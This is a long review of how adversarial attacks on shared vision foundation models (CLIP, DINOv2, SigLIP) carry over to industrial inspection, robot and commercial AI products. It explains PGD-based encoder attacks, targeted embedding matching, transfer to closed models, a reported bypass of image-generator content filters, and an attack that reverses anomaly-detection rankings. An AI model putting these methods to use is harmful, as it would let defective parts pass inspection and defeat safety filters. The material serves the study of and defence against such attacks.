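# Adversarial robustness of shared foundation models and the reliability of industrial products built on them

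## How products come to depend on one pre-trained model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that an organisation trains once on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University chose the word "foundation" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as the base for others. Well-known examples from OpenAI are the GPT models, which generate text, and CLIP, which links images to written descriptions.

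The model provider trains the foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. The product maker builds on that model, and the operator, such as a factory or a hospital, uses the finished product. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, gives the economic reason for this division of labour: training such a model can cost millions of dollars, whereas adapting one takes little labelled data. Product makers tend to lack labelled data. For example, a foundry that wants a camera to spot cracked castings may have many photographs of good castings but perhaps a dozen of cracked ones.

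"Industrial" takes in a good deal here: cameras that look for scratches or bad welds, robot arms, assistants that help a technician diagnose a machine or an engineer draft a design, and software that reads documents or answers customers. Foundation models have not taken over all of this. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which draws on interviews from December 2024 to April 2025, calls the uptake of AI in European manufacturing modest. It gives convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that a firm trains on its own labelled pictures, as the typical method for visual quality control. So plenty of inspection cameras now at work may contain no foundation model. (Many of the older networks do start from weights that someone else trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, so borrowing is nothing new.)

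### Four ways of building on a model

The simplest way to build a product on a pre-trained model is to call the model over a network. The product sends a question or a picture to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The product maker writes the instructions that go with each request, decides which documents to attach, and can check the answer before anyone acts on it, but controls little else. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) points out that with a fully closed model, the source code, the training data and the weights (the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes) all stay hidden. A company that builds a maintenance assistant this way can test it only from outside, and the results may no longer hold if the provider later changes the model.

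A product maker can also download part of a model, usually the encoder, and use it unchanged. An encoder turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get embeddings that lie close together, so a small task-specific component can use them to complete the task. In the inspection method AnomalyDINO, this component only has to compare embeddings. The method runs a few photographs of good parts through DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without captions or labels, to get an embedding for each small patch. It then runs a photograph of a new part through the same encoder and treats a patch as suspicious if its embedding lies far from those of the good parts. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes the results as strong, with no further training of the encoder.

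*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of industrial vision, explains that a good pre-trained encoder appeals to product makers who have some normal images but no design drawings or pictures of defects. The review also notes that distances between embeddings compare appearances but cannot confirm that a part has the right shape or position, and that someone must still turn those distances into a decision to pass or reject. The product maker owns that decision rule, the reference images and the small component on top of the encoder, and can also examine the encoder's weights. Repairing the encoder is harder because changing its weights shifts the embeddings, so the maker must then redo the stored references and the decision threshold.

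Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the training on the product maker's own data, which changes either all the weights or a small added set. Robot control uses it heavily. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements, and developers seldom train them from scratch. *VLM4VLA* (2026) lists OpenVLA as built on Meta's language model Llama 2 and two image encoders, DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP, and another robot model, pi0, as built on Google's PaliGemma. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) names much the same encoders as common choices and adds that developers typically keep the language model frozen or tune it lightly.

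A product maker who fine-tunes can in principle change all of a model's weights, but changing only some of them can work better. Bommasani and colleagues cite image experiments in which freezing the model and training only the top part gave better results on unfamiliar data than fine-tuning the whole model. They also cite a theoretical analysis in which full fine-tuning distorts the features that made the model useful. The product maker also usually has no access to the original training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had annotators review the most-downloaded open models of each week since 2020. Models whose training data was disclosed and available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

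Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing one. A product maker might run a large model over a million unlabelled factory images, record its answers, and train a compact model to reproduce them, then install the compact model in a camera. The product maker holds all the new model's weights and can change them, and the new model keeps running if the large model's provider shuts down. But the new model may have been trained on the answers, including the mistakes, of a model whose weights the product maker could never inspect, and its file need not record where those answers came from.

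Real products mix these methods, so they can depend on one pre-trained model through another. *SemiFA* (2026), for example, is a research system that writes failure-analysis reports for semiconductor plants. It uses DINOv2 to classify defects and find similar past cases, and LLaVA-1.6 to write the reports. LLaVA's original design joined a language model to a CLIP encoder. An audit of such a system therefore has to cover OpenAI's CLIP as well as Meta's DINOv2, though the plan lists only DINOv2 as the component for examining defects. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of about 26,000 papers, reports that CLIP commonly serves as the frozen encoder inside later models.

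A product maker may also install a version of the model that one unknown party has adapted and another has repackaged. Laufer and colleagues trace one IBM language model through five generations to 146 publicly listed derivatives, and find that about a third of all models on the same site have no descriptive document. Longpre and colleagues find that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for instance by compressing them, account for over 22% of recent downloads.

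### Attacks, robustness and reliability

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. For example, when researchers stuck a label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Bommasani and colleagues explain how a product could inherit this weakness. A face-recognition system doesn't need to read, but if its maker builds it on CLIP, its embeddings still respond to printed words, and a person might evade it by wearing clothes with text on them.

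Most experiments use subtler changes and limit them with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, a common rule is that |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value. Brightness normally runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128. A shift of 8 is about 3% of the range, and people often fail to notice it. The label on the apple far exceeds this limit, though only over a small area, so a model that withstands every change within 8/255 might still misclassify an object with a sticker on it.

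Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, one of the criteria that NIST, the US standards institute, uses to classify them in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and must work from its answers or from a substitute model. Substitutes are useful because an attack built on one model may succeed against another, which is called transfer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. If an attacker alters 100 photographs of cracked castings and the camera passes 60 of them, the rate is 60%. The rate means little without the budget, the attacker's access and the intended failure, since getting any wrong answer from a model is easier than getting a chosen one.

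Shared encoders blur the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. A product maker may keep its own software secret, but if the underlying encoder is public, an attacker can download the larger part of the product. Bommasani and colleagues observe that this also makes models easier to steal, because the thief only has to reconstruct the difference between the product and the public model, which may be a very simple function.

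NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also uses "robustness" more broadly, for a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. In a factory, the usual circumstances are dirt on the lens, an aging lamp, or a new batch of steel with a different sheen. These disturbances arise without regard to the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker searches for them. Let L(x) be the error on an input x. Robustness to ordinary variation concerns the average of L(x + δ) over the disturbances δ that the factory produces, whereas robustness to an attacker concerns the maximum of L(x + δ) over every δ within the budget. A model can do well on the average and badly on the maximum. Bommasani and colleagues reported this pattern in 2021. CLIP held up surprisingly well under natural changes in data, but large scale had given foundation models little protection against worst-case perturbations.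 The OECD chapter also separates the two, listing changing light among the difficulties of quality control and adversarial attacks among those of safety and security systems.

Reliability is broader than robustness. According to a draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, an existing quality model for AI treats robustness as one component of reliability. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly. This definition is useful for models, but an operator buys a product and cares whether the line ships cracked castings over a year of shifts. A draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards comes closer to this, with a "reliability level" that measures failure-free operation over a specified period. A product with a fragile encoder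 may still be reliable if an ultrasonic test catches what the camera misses. Even a very robust model can't make a product reliable if the product stops whenever the network connection drops.

### How concentrated the dependence is

The most detailed counts come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 3,859 applications on the site and identified 2,975 models that these use directly. They then followed fine-tuning links from each model to those it was built from and those built from it. This produced a sample of 109,211 models, of which 98,436, or 90.1%, trace back to just 161 root models. That share can't be applied directly to the whole site. The sample also favours large families of related models, because finding one member leads to collecting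 the others. Direct use appears much less concentrated. Of the 2,975 models, 2,059 are each used by a single application. One CLIP encoder appears in 60 applications, about 3% of the 2,008 that declare which models they use.

Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that concentration changed over time. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together held between 40% and 60% of the total. Their share then fell steeply as volunteers and small groups took up image generation. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which together had 14% of the most recent year's downloads. For most of these trends, they count a download only if the model is less than a year old, because automatic processes inflate the totals for old models without reflecting real use. This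 is sensible for measuring popularity but less helpful for industrial products, which may well keep an encoder from 2021 or 2023 for as long as the machine lasts. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many products depend on a model, since one copy can end up in ten thousand cameras.

Surveys come closer to measuring commercial dependence, though the best of them covers finance. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge study whose partners include the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, found that 63% of financial firms run internal workflows on external foundation models. OpenAI supplies 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. Many firms use several providers, so some of the 76% may have a good alternative to OpenAI. The survey's answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Global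 News. In ZEW Mannheim's *Digital Sovereignty*, a representative survey of about 1,100 German companies in September 2025, roughly one manufacturer in four felt highly reliant on non-European providers of generative AI, six percentage points more than in 2024. These answers are impressions, and the study's director suspects that small firms underestimate their reliance because they rarely deal with such providers directly and may not recognise indirect dependence.

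The OECD's work on competition in AI markets offers evidence on the other side. It observes that prices for foundation models have fallen and that technological leadership has changed hands repeatedly, though it expects the structural risks, such as concentrated computing power and data, to grow. A contested market gives a product maker alternatives but does not make switching cheap, especially for a product whose thresholds and reference images all depend on one encoder. None of these counts shows how many of the cameras and robots on offer contain the same encoder, which is what a factory manager would most like to know.

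### Inherited defects and shared protection

Bommasani and colleagues argue that sharing a model among many products has both benefits and risks. They compare the foundation model to an operating system. Because so many applications depend on it, it may become a single point of failure and an attractive target. Malicious examples in its training data might affect every product built on it. An input that pushes the model's embeddings far from their correct values could more easily transfer to the adapted applications, since they all use those embeddings. The provider is also a more familiar point of failure if it holds customers' data or if an attacker can flood its servers with computationally demanding requests.

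Products can inherit a shared model's strengths as well as its weaknesses. The authors describe a security "choke point", where one defence covers everything downstream. They cite work from 2019 in which a model that resisted adversarial examples kept its resistance after adaptation to other tasks. They also argue that a layer serving many applications attracts more attacks, but can draw on far more money and skill for its defence than any one application could. A firm with six engineers that makes weld-inspection cameras, for example, is not going to run its own adversarial training programme.

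Both halves seem right, but neither is guaranteed. Whether a product inherits a defect depends on how its maker built it. If the encoder is unchanged, its embeddings carry over nearly all of its defects, although the part built on top may happen not to use the affected numbers. Fine-tuning may weaken a defect or leave it unchanged. The report's summary states without qualification that adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects, while its security chapter mostly uses "might" and "could", which is better wording.

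Products inherit a shared model's weaknesses with the original download, but more has to go right for them to benefit from better robustness. Someone must first produce a robust model, and adaptation must not undo the robustness, as it might if full fine-tuning distorts what the model has learned. The secured model must then reach the products. The comparison with operating systems is weak on this point, because an operating-system vendor can often release a patch that leaves applications working as before. A more robust encoder produces different embeddings, so every product maker who wants the benefit must refit and retest. Bommasani and colleagues concede that even with a well-secured model, applications would still need designs that enforce their own guarantees, as software on a secure operating system does.

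### How failure spreads

An attacker's possible routes depend on how the maker built the product. The obvious route is to alter the input. An attacker can prepare an image or text against a public model and try it on any product that contains that model. Published experiments have measured how often this works.

The defect may instead lie in the model itself, because someone tampered with the training data or with the model file before it reached the product maker. The attacker then does not need to know which products exist. Each repackager and intermediate adapter on Hugging Face is one more place where someone can alter the file.

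Products built on the same model can share errors even without an attacker. If two products use the same encoder, and it gives a hairline crack nearly the same embedding as a harmless scratch, both may pass a cracked part. This is a problem when one product is meant to check the other, and Bommasani and colleagues warned of failures that span both critical functions and their failsafes. A July 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reported in CNA's *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review*, also named shared models as a possible source of common points of failure.

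Last, the service can stop or change. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) quotes Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software firm Avantra, on an order that summer for Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. He says the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Customers who had planned for the loss of a supplier barely noticed, he says, but the rest had to scramble. The shutdown would not have affected a camera that inspects castings with a downloaded encoder on its own hardware.

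## How one altered input can break several products

An attacker can fool a product built on a public encoder without knowing which defects the product looks for, what threshold it applies or what happens to its answer. A very small encoder is enough to show why.

### A toy encoder

Suppose an encoder takes a picture of 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and reduces it to a single number, called a feature. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, which is +0.1 for some pixels and −0.1 for the rest, and adds up the results. For one photograph of a metal part without defects, the feature is 0.1.

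Two firms use this encoder. One makes an inspection camera that raises a defect alarm if the feature exceeds 0.25. The other makes a robot-arm distance sensor that multiplies the feature by 5 and reports the result in metres. For this photograph, the alarm stays off and the sensor reports 0.5 m.

An attacker who has heard of neither firm downloads the encoder and reads its weights. The attacker then brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights, each by 0.03, which is slightly less than the common budget of 8/255. Each change raises the feature by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so the 100 changes together raise it by 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4. The camera now rejects a sound part, and the sensor reports 2.0 m for an object 0.5 m away.

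The changes are tiny, but they all push the feature in the same direction. If the attacker had brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.03 at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the feature would typically have moved by about 0.03 (√100 × 0.003). The alarm would have stayed off and the distance would have been wrong by about 15 cm. Dust and aging lamps cause changes closer to this random kind. The difference grows with the number of pixels, because the effect of coordinated changes is proportional to that number, while the effect of random changes is proportional only to its square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so in an encoder of this simple kind coordinated changes would have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones.

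The attacker doesn't control how each product uses the feature. Raising the feature's value caused a false alarm. To get a cracked part past the same camera, the attacker would have to lower the value instead, and would have to know or guess this. A camera with a threshold of 0.5 would still have given the right answer. But real encoders produce hundreds of features, and an attacker can shift many of them at once, so a product's threshold is less likely to protect it by chance.

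### Finding the changes in a real encoder

A given pixel always has the same effect in the toy encoder, but in a real one its effect depends on the other pixels, so no fixed list of weights shows which way to change it. The attacker can instead compute the gradient, which measures how much some quantity would rise or fall if each pixel in the current picture changed slightly. Standard machine-learning software does this automatically, because training also relies on gradients. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the attacker changes the picture slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The usual procedure of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD).

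Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, describe about the simplest version for a shared encoder. The attacker runs the original picture x₀ through the encoder f and stores the embedding. Next the attacker adds a little random noise, because the distance between two identical embeddings gives no direction to move in. Each step then updates the altered picture x:

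x ← clip(x + α · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the distance between f(x) and f(x₀), sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and α is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, clipping (the "projection" in the name) sets it back to that limit. The formula uses only the picture and the encoder, with no term for a label, a threshold or a task.

Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers on public encoders and report that this attack was nearly as successful as one with full access to the classifier. It also did much better than a black-box attack, but they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image. According to their own review, such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

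### What happens to the tasks on top

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), Silva, Becattini and Seidenari attacked the encoder's attention as well as its embedding. The most common versions of CLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and, for each patch, computes attention weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the patch draws on every other patch.

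The attention objective multiplies each attention weight for the original image by the corresponding weight for the altered image and adds up the products. A product is large only when both weights are large. Because the weights must add up to 1, making the total small moves attention from the patches that mattered in the original to patches that mattered less. In a photograph of a cracked casting, the encoder might draw mostly on the background and hardly at all on the crack.

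The embedding objective pushes the embeddings of the original and altered images apart. The equation as printed would pull them together, but the text clearly describes pushing them apart. At each of 250 gradient steps, the method rebalances the two objectives and clips the result to stay within the budget. The attacker needs the image and the encoder, but no labels or captions.

With a budget of 8/255, the models failed almost completely on several tasks. CLIP, which can classify an image without further training by choosing the label whose embedding is closest to the image's, had 0% accuracy on 1,000 altered photographs. BLIP-2, which writes captions using a CLIP encoder, fell from 1.29 to 0.07 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human-written ones. In segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to a type of object, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from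 0.42 to 0.008. The error in depth estimates roughly tripled, from 0.49 to 1.46.

An attack designed specifically for depth estimation raised that error to 2.60, more than the task-agnostic attack did. For segmentation, the specialised attack reduced the overlap to 0.010, which was no better than the task-agnostic result. Of the two objectives, pushing the embeddings apart was more effective against classification and image-caption matching, which depend on the image as a whole, while disrupting attention did more damage to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on what is next to what in the image.

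Access to the weights made attacks much more effective. Two black-box methods that only queried CLIP left it with more than 40% accuracy at the same budget. With the weights, an attack at a quarter of that budget (2/255) kept CLIP from ranking a correct caption first for over 99% of the images in two standard collections.

These experiments do not show one altered photograph breaking five products. Silva and colleagues used two base-sized CLIP encoders for classification, a larger one for captioning, and DINOv2 for segmentation and depth, and they made a separate perturbation for each image and encoder. Even the two DINOv2 tasks used different sets of photographs. Silva and colleagues note that one attack is enough when two tasks share an encoder, which follows from how the attack works, but their tables don't include a test of this on the same images.

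Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) come closer to that test in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They froze a small DINOv2 encoder and trained two components on top of it, one to classify photographs and one to segment them. They then attacked the encoder without using either component. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the segmentation score fell from 81.4 to 11.6. Pixel values typically changed by about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack tailored to segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%, so attacking the encoder alone was the more effective way to disrupt both products.

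Ordinary disturbances barely affected the same system. Accuracy stayed at 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression and at 95.3% when brightness was doubled. A product maker who ran only those checks could reasonably have called the system robust.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, the Google model on which the robot controller pi0 is built. They altered images to disturb its SigLIP encoder, which took little compute because they never ran the much larger language model behind it. PaliGemma's captioning score fell from 131.4 to 16.4 (CIDEr again, multiplied by 100). Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because guessing alone gets half of those right. The researchers concede that their altered images do not withstand resizing or flipping, which is a practical weakness because many products resize every image before processing it.

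### Choosing the wrong answer

Pushing an embedding away from its correct position causes an error, but the attacker has little control over which one. An attacker who wants cracked castings to pass inspection needs the system to classify them as sound, and false alarms would only draw attention.

Let h be whatever the product maker has built on top of the encoder f, and suppose that h receives only the embedding. If the altered picture x′ has the same embedding as another picture t, then h(f(x′)) = h(f(t)), whatever h is. An attacker can therefore choose a photograph t of a perfect casting and alter a photograph of a cracked one until its embedding matches. The match needn't be exact, provided that both embeddings fall on the same side of the product's thresholds. The guarantee no longer holds if the product also uses other data, such as a weight measurement.

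Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, built an attack on this principle and called t the "threat image". They trained a second network to produce suitable noise for any picture it receives, instead of optimising the noise for each picture separately. They then measured how often a classifier built on the encoder put the altered picture in the same class as the threat image.

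Averaged over ten encoders, this happened in 61% to 100% of cases, depending on which image collections the attacker and the product maker had used. The 61% came from a network trained on one collection and tested against a classifier for quite different animal photographs, so an attacker gains something from knowing roughly what kind of images the product handles. The averages against a CLIP encoder were 89% to nearly 100%. The noise had to be tailored to each picture to work this well, since one fixed pattern for all pictures averaged between 9% and 76%.

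Most of these encoders were small networks trained on CIFAR10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than those from industrial cameras. The paper gives no numerical limit on the changes to an image. Instead, the attack's training balances success against visual quality, and the paper reports that a stronger emphasis on success made the changes noticeable. The success rates are therefore hard to compare with those of attacks limited to changes of 8/255.

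### From public encoders to closed models

All these attackers had the encoder that the target used. Against a closed model, they would have to craft the altered input on a public model and rely on it also working on the closed one.

The 2025 evidence on whether attacks transfer between models was fairly reassuring. Silva and colleagues altered images to attack one CLIP model, then tested them on three other models that match images with text. The attack succeeded between 2.4% and 6.4% of the time when the task was to find the right caption. They called transfer an open problem. Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer among 18 encoders and found it rare and without a clear pattern. It was more likely between different sizes of the same model, but still inconsistent.

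Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, got very different results against the leading commercial models of early 2026. They chose a target image or phrase and altered a picture until several public CLIP models gave it an embedding close to the target's. They used ordinary PGD with random distortions of the picture along the way, a technique they date to 2016. Most of their attacks used a budget of 8/255.

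The paper's headline success rate of 22% to 100% combines tests of quite different things. One test used altered photographs of ten celebrities to try to make models mistake each person for each of the other nine. The models gave the intended wrong name in 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54% (Grok 4.2) of cases, and failed to name the person actually shown in 84% to 96%. The 100% figure comes from tests of content filters, in which image generators accepted 70% to 100% of requests that they had refused before the alteration.

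GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to identify people, so Zhang and colleagues left them out of the celebrity test. Better evidence on these two models comes from a test that used eight news photographs of real events, altered to resemble the phrase "fake news". When asked whether the photographs were authentic, Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5%, Grok 4.2 97.5%, and a Gemini 3 image model 100%. Eight photographs are a small sample, though each model answered five times per photograph.

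In an example closer to what a purchasing assistant might do, six models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheap watch to resemble a Rolex, all six recommended the cheap one.

The two papers differ in almost every respect that might affect transfer:

| | Silva and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Push the embedding away from the original | Pull the embedding towards a chosen target |
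| Models used to build the attack | One CLIP model | Several CLIP models |
| Budget | Not stated for the transfer test; 2/255 in the other retrieval tests | 8/255 in most tests, up to 32/255 for images with text |
| Gradient steps | 250 | 15,000 |
| Models attacked | Three public retrieval models | Commercial models |
| Success | 2% to 6% in finding captions | 22% to 100% in the identity and filter tests |

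The toy encoder shows why the number of source models should matter. Suppose a second encoder's weights have the same sign as the first one's for 60 pixels and the opposite sign for 40, and its feature also starts at 0.1. The original attack raises this feature by 60 × 0.003 and lowers it by 40 × 0.003, so it ends at 0.16, too low to trigger an alarm set at 0.25. If the attacker has both encoders and changes only the 60 pixels on which they agree, both features rise from 0.1 to 0.28, and both alarms sound. This attack is weaker on the first encoder than the original, but it works on both and has a better chance of working on a third. With half the budget, the same 60 changes would add only 0.09 to each feature, and neither alarm would sound.

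In tests, attacks built on several models have transferred better than attacks built on one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of AI agents that work under price limits, reports that attacks built on a single public model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Using both models together raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. The figures are rounded and the paper calls them descriptive, but the jump from one model to two is large. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports that its improvement depends on using three CLIP models rather than one. The explanation in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is that changes learned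 from one model may exploit peculiarities that other models don't share.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, success in making a model name a chosen celebrity was near zero for every model at a budget of 4/255, and considerably higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. Silva and colleagues' budget of 2/255 might therefore explain much of their low figures by itself. The threshold varies with the task, however. In another test, altering an image towards a toy watch made of candy was enough at 4/255 to make most models stop recommending an Apple Watch.

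The attacker's aim probably matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. An attack that only pushes an embedding away from its starting point can do so in countless directions, and the easiest one may not correspond to anything in another encoder. But any good encoder has to represent a target such as "dog" or "Rolex". Zhang and colleagues started from random noise, pulled it towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", and got a pattern in which a smoking figure and bits of the words are visible. So the attack seems to work partly by drawing a faint picture of the target, which other models can also detect. Zhang and colleagues accept that an attentive person may notice it too. No experiment has varied aim, budget, steps and source models one at a time between the two set-ups, so how much each contributes is unknown.

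Better methods have since raised the success rate without more source models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared how CLIP and other models arrange the same images in their internal layers. They found that the models resemble each other more in some layers shortly before the last than in the last layer itself. Their attack used several late layers, whereas earlier attacks had generally used only the last. It succeeded on average 77.1% of the time on ten commercial models, against 36.2% for an older method with the same three CLIP models. On GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 29.1% to 77.2%. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed.

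One altered image made six commercial models describe the same market scene, which wasn't in the image. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably prevent the error and sometimes made it worse. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar cases in the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. But a firm that sends a photograph to two providers as a cross-check could get the same wrong answer from both.

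Attacks still transfer somewhat better between closely related models. In a preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports 82% success on the CLIP encoder used as its reference, 52% on a close relative, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on another encoder outside the CLIP family. Lei and colleagues also tested transfer among encoders with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Excluding each encoder's attack on itself, average success rates ranged from 56% to 81%, with rates for single pairs as low as 4%.

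Printed text also makes the attack harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested, probably because the models read printed text well. For a box of acne medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy, they needed a budget of 32/255 to make five of six models describe it as safe to take. The frequency-domain attack isn't designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text, so software that reads engineering drawings or delivery notes may be harder to attack than software that inspects parts. However, a real attacker could choose pictures and targets by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did. An attacker could also try many versions in private and use only one that works, so a success rate of 22% per attempt gives little protection.

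### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a public encoder gives a product maker a version that no outsider has. Pulfer and colleagues measured how much this protects against attacks by building attacks on public encoders and trying them on fine-tuned versions. With the DINOv2 encoder unchanged, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 0.2%. It was 10.4% after LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Results for two other encoders were similar, at 14% to 16% after LoRA and 85% to 87% after full fine-tuning.

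Lei and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their targeted attack still succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the encoder, even though they let the whole encoder change during fine-tuning. They suggest that its weights hardly changed, because the pre-trained encoder was already close to a good solution and most of the learning took place in the new component on top. This may well explain why the two results differ, since Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs, while Lei and colleagues used STL10, which has 5,000 for training. If so, knowing that a product uses a fine-tuned encoder reveals little about its exposure without some measure of how much the encoder has changed.

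Arakelyan and colleagues have the largest set of comparisons, about 20,000. Attacks they built on substitute classifiers that shared the target's encoder were much less effective when the target's maker had trained all the weights, but a simple attack on the encoder alone remained effective however the maker had trained the target. On average, an attacker who had only the public encoder did at least as well as one who knew the whole training recipe but lacked the weights. A product maker therefore gains little by keeping its data and training method secret if the encoder is public.

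The foundry with a dozen photographs of cracked castings is in the worst position because it has far too little data to move an encoder a long way from the public version. It would sensibly leave the encoder frozen or use LoRA, which preserves nearly all of the weakness. Even extensive fine-tuning defeats only attacks built on the public version. It gives no protection against someone who extracts the weights from an installed camera and runs PGD on them, though an encoder trained to resist such attacks might give some.

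Fine-tuned language models also inherit vulnerabilities from their base models. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a base model work better against its fine-tuned versions than attacks developed on unrelated models. Keeping a fine-tuned model private therefore gives a firm only limited protection if an attacker knows its base model.

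## What has been shown for factory inspection and robots

Most of the attacks described so far used photographs of animals, people or everyday objects. Researchers have also attacked industrial systems directly, both inspection software that looks for defects and robot arms that follow written instructions.

### Finding defects from a few good samples

AnomalyDINO checks a new part by comparing its DINOv2 embeddings with those of a few good parts. Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *AnomalyDINO*, give the exact rule. The method stores the embedding of every patch of 14 by 14 pixels from the good photographs in a collection M. For each patch embedding p from a new photograph, it then finds the distance to the nearest stored one:

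d(p) = min over m in M of [1 − cos(p, m)]

Here cos(p, m) is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so the distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A patch that shows a crack has no close match in M because none of the good photographs contained a crack.

The part's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels has 1,024 patches, so the score depends on about ten of them. Using only the largest distance could cause a good part to be rejected because of one odd patch, a real risk when M comes from only a few photographs. Averaging all the distances would hide a small crack among a thousand normal patches.

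None of this requires training. With one photograph of a good part per product, the method reached an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec-AD, a public collection of pictures of 15 kinds of product and material. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold for rejecting a part.

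A firm that has labelled pictures of defects has less reason to use a frozen encoder. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* reports tests by the tyre maker Michelin and a French university in which a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, showed no clear advantage over encoders with older ImageNet training. After full fine-tuning, DINOv3 did better than those encoders on ordinary photographs but worse on X-ray images of castings. The attack described next therefore applies to inspection from a few defect-free samples, which is only one part of visual inspection.

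### An attack that reverses the ranking

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, gave their attacker the encoder, the stored embeddings, the scoring rule, and the location of each defect. PGD needs a gradient, but the scoring rule's gradient is too noisy to follow because the nearest stored embedding can change from one step to the next. They therefore used 50 more photographs of good parts to train a small network that takes a patch's embedding and predicts its distance to the nearest stored one. The predictions put patches in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.85 for every product. They then ran 20 steps of PGD through this network and the encoder, with a budget of 8/255.

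With four reference photographs per product, the AUROC on MVTec-AD fell from 97.5% to 25.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For a randomly chosen good part and faulty part, the good one now gets the higher anomaly score about three times out of four.

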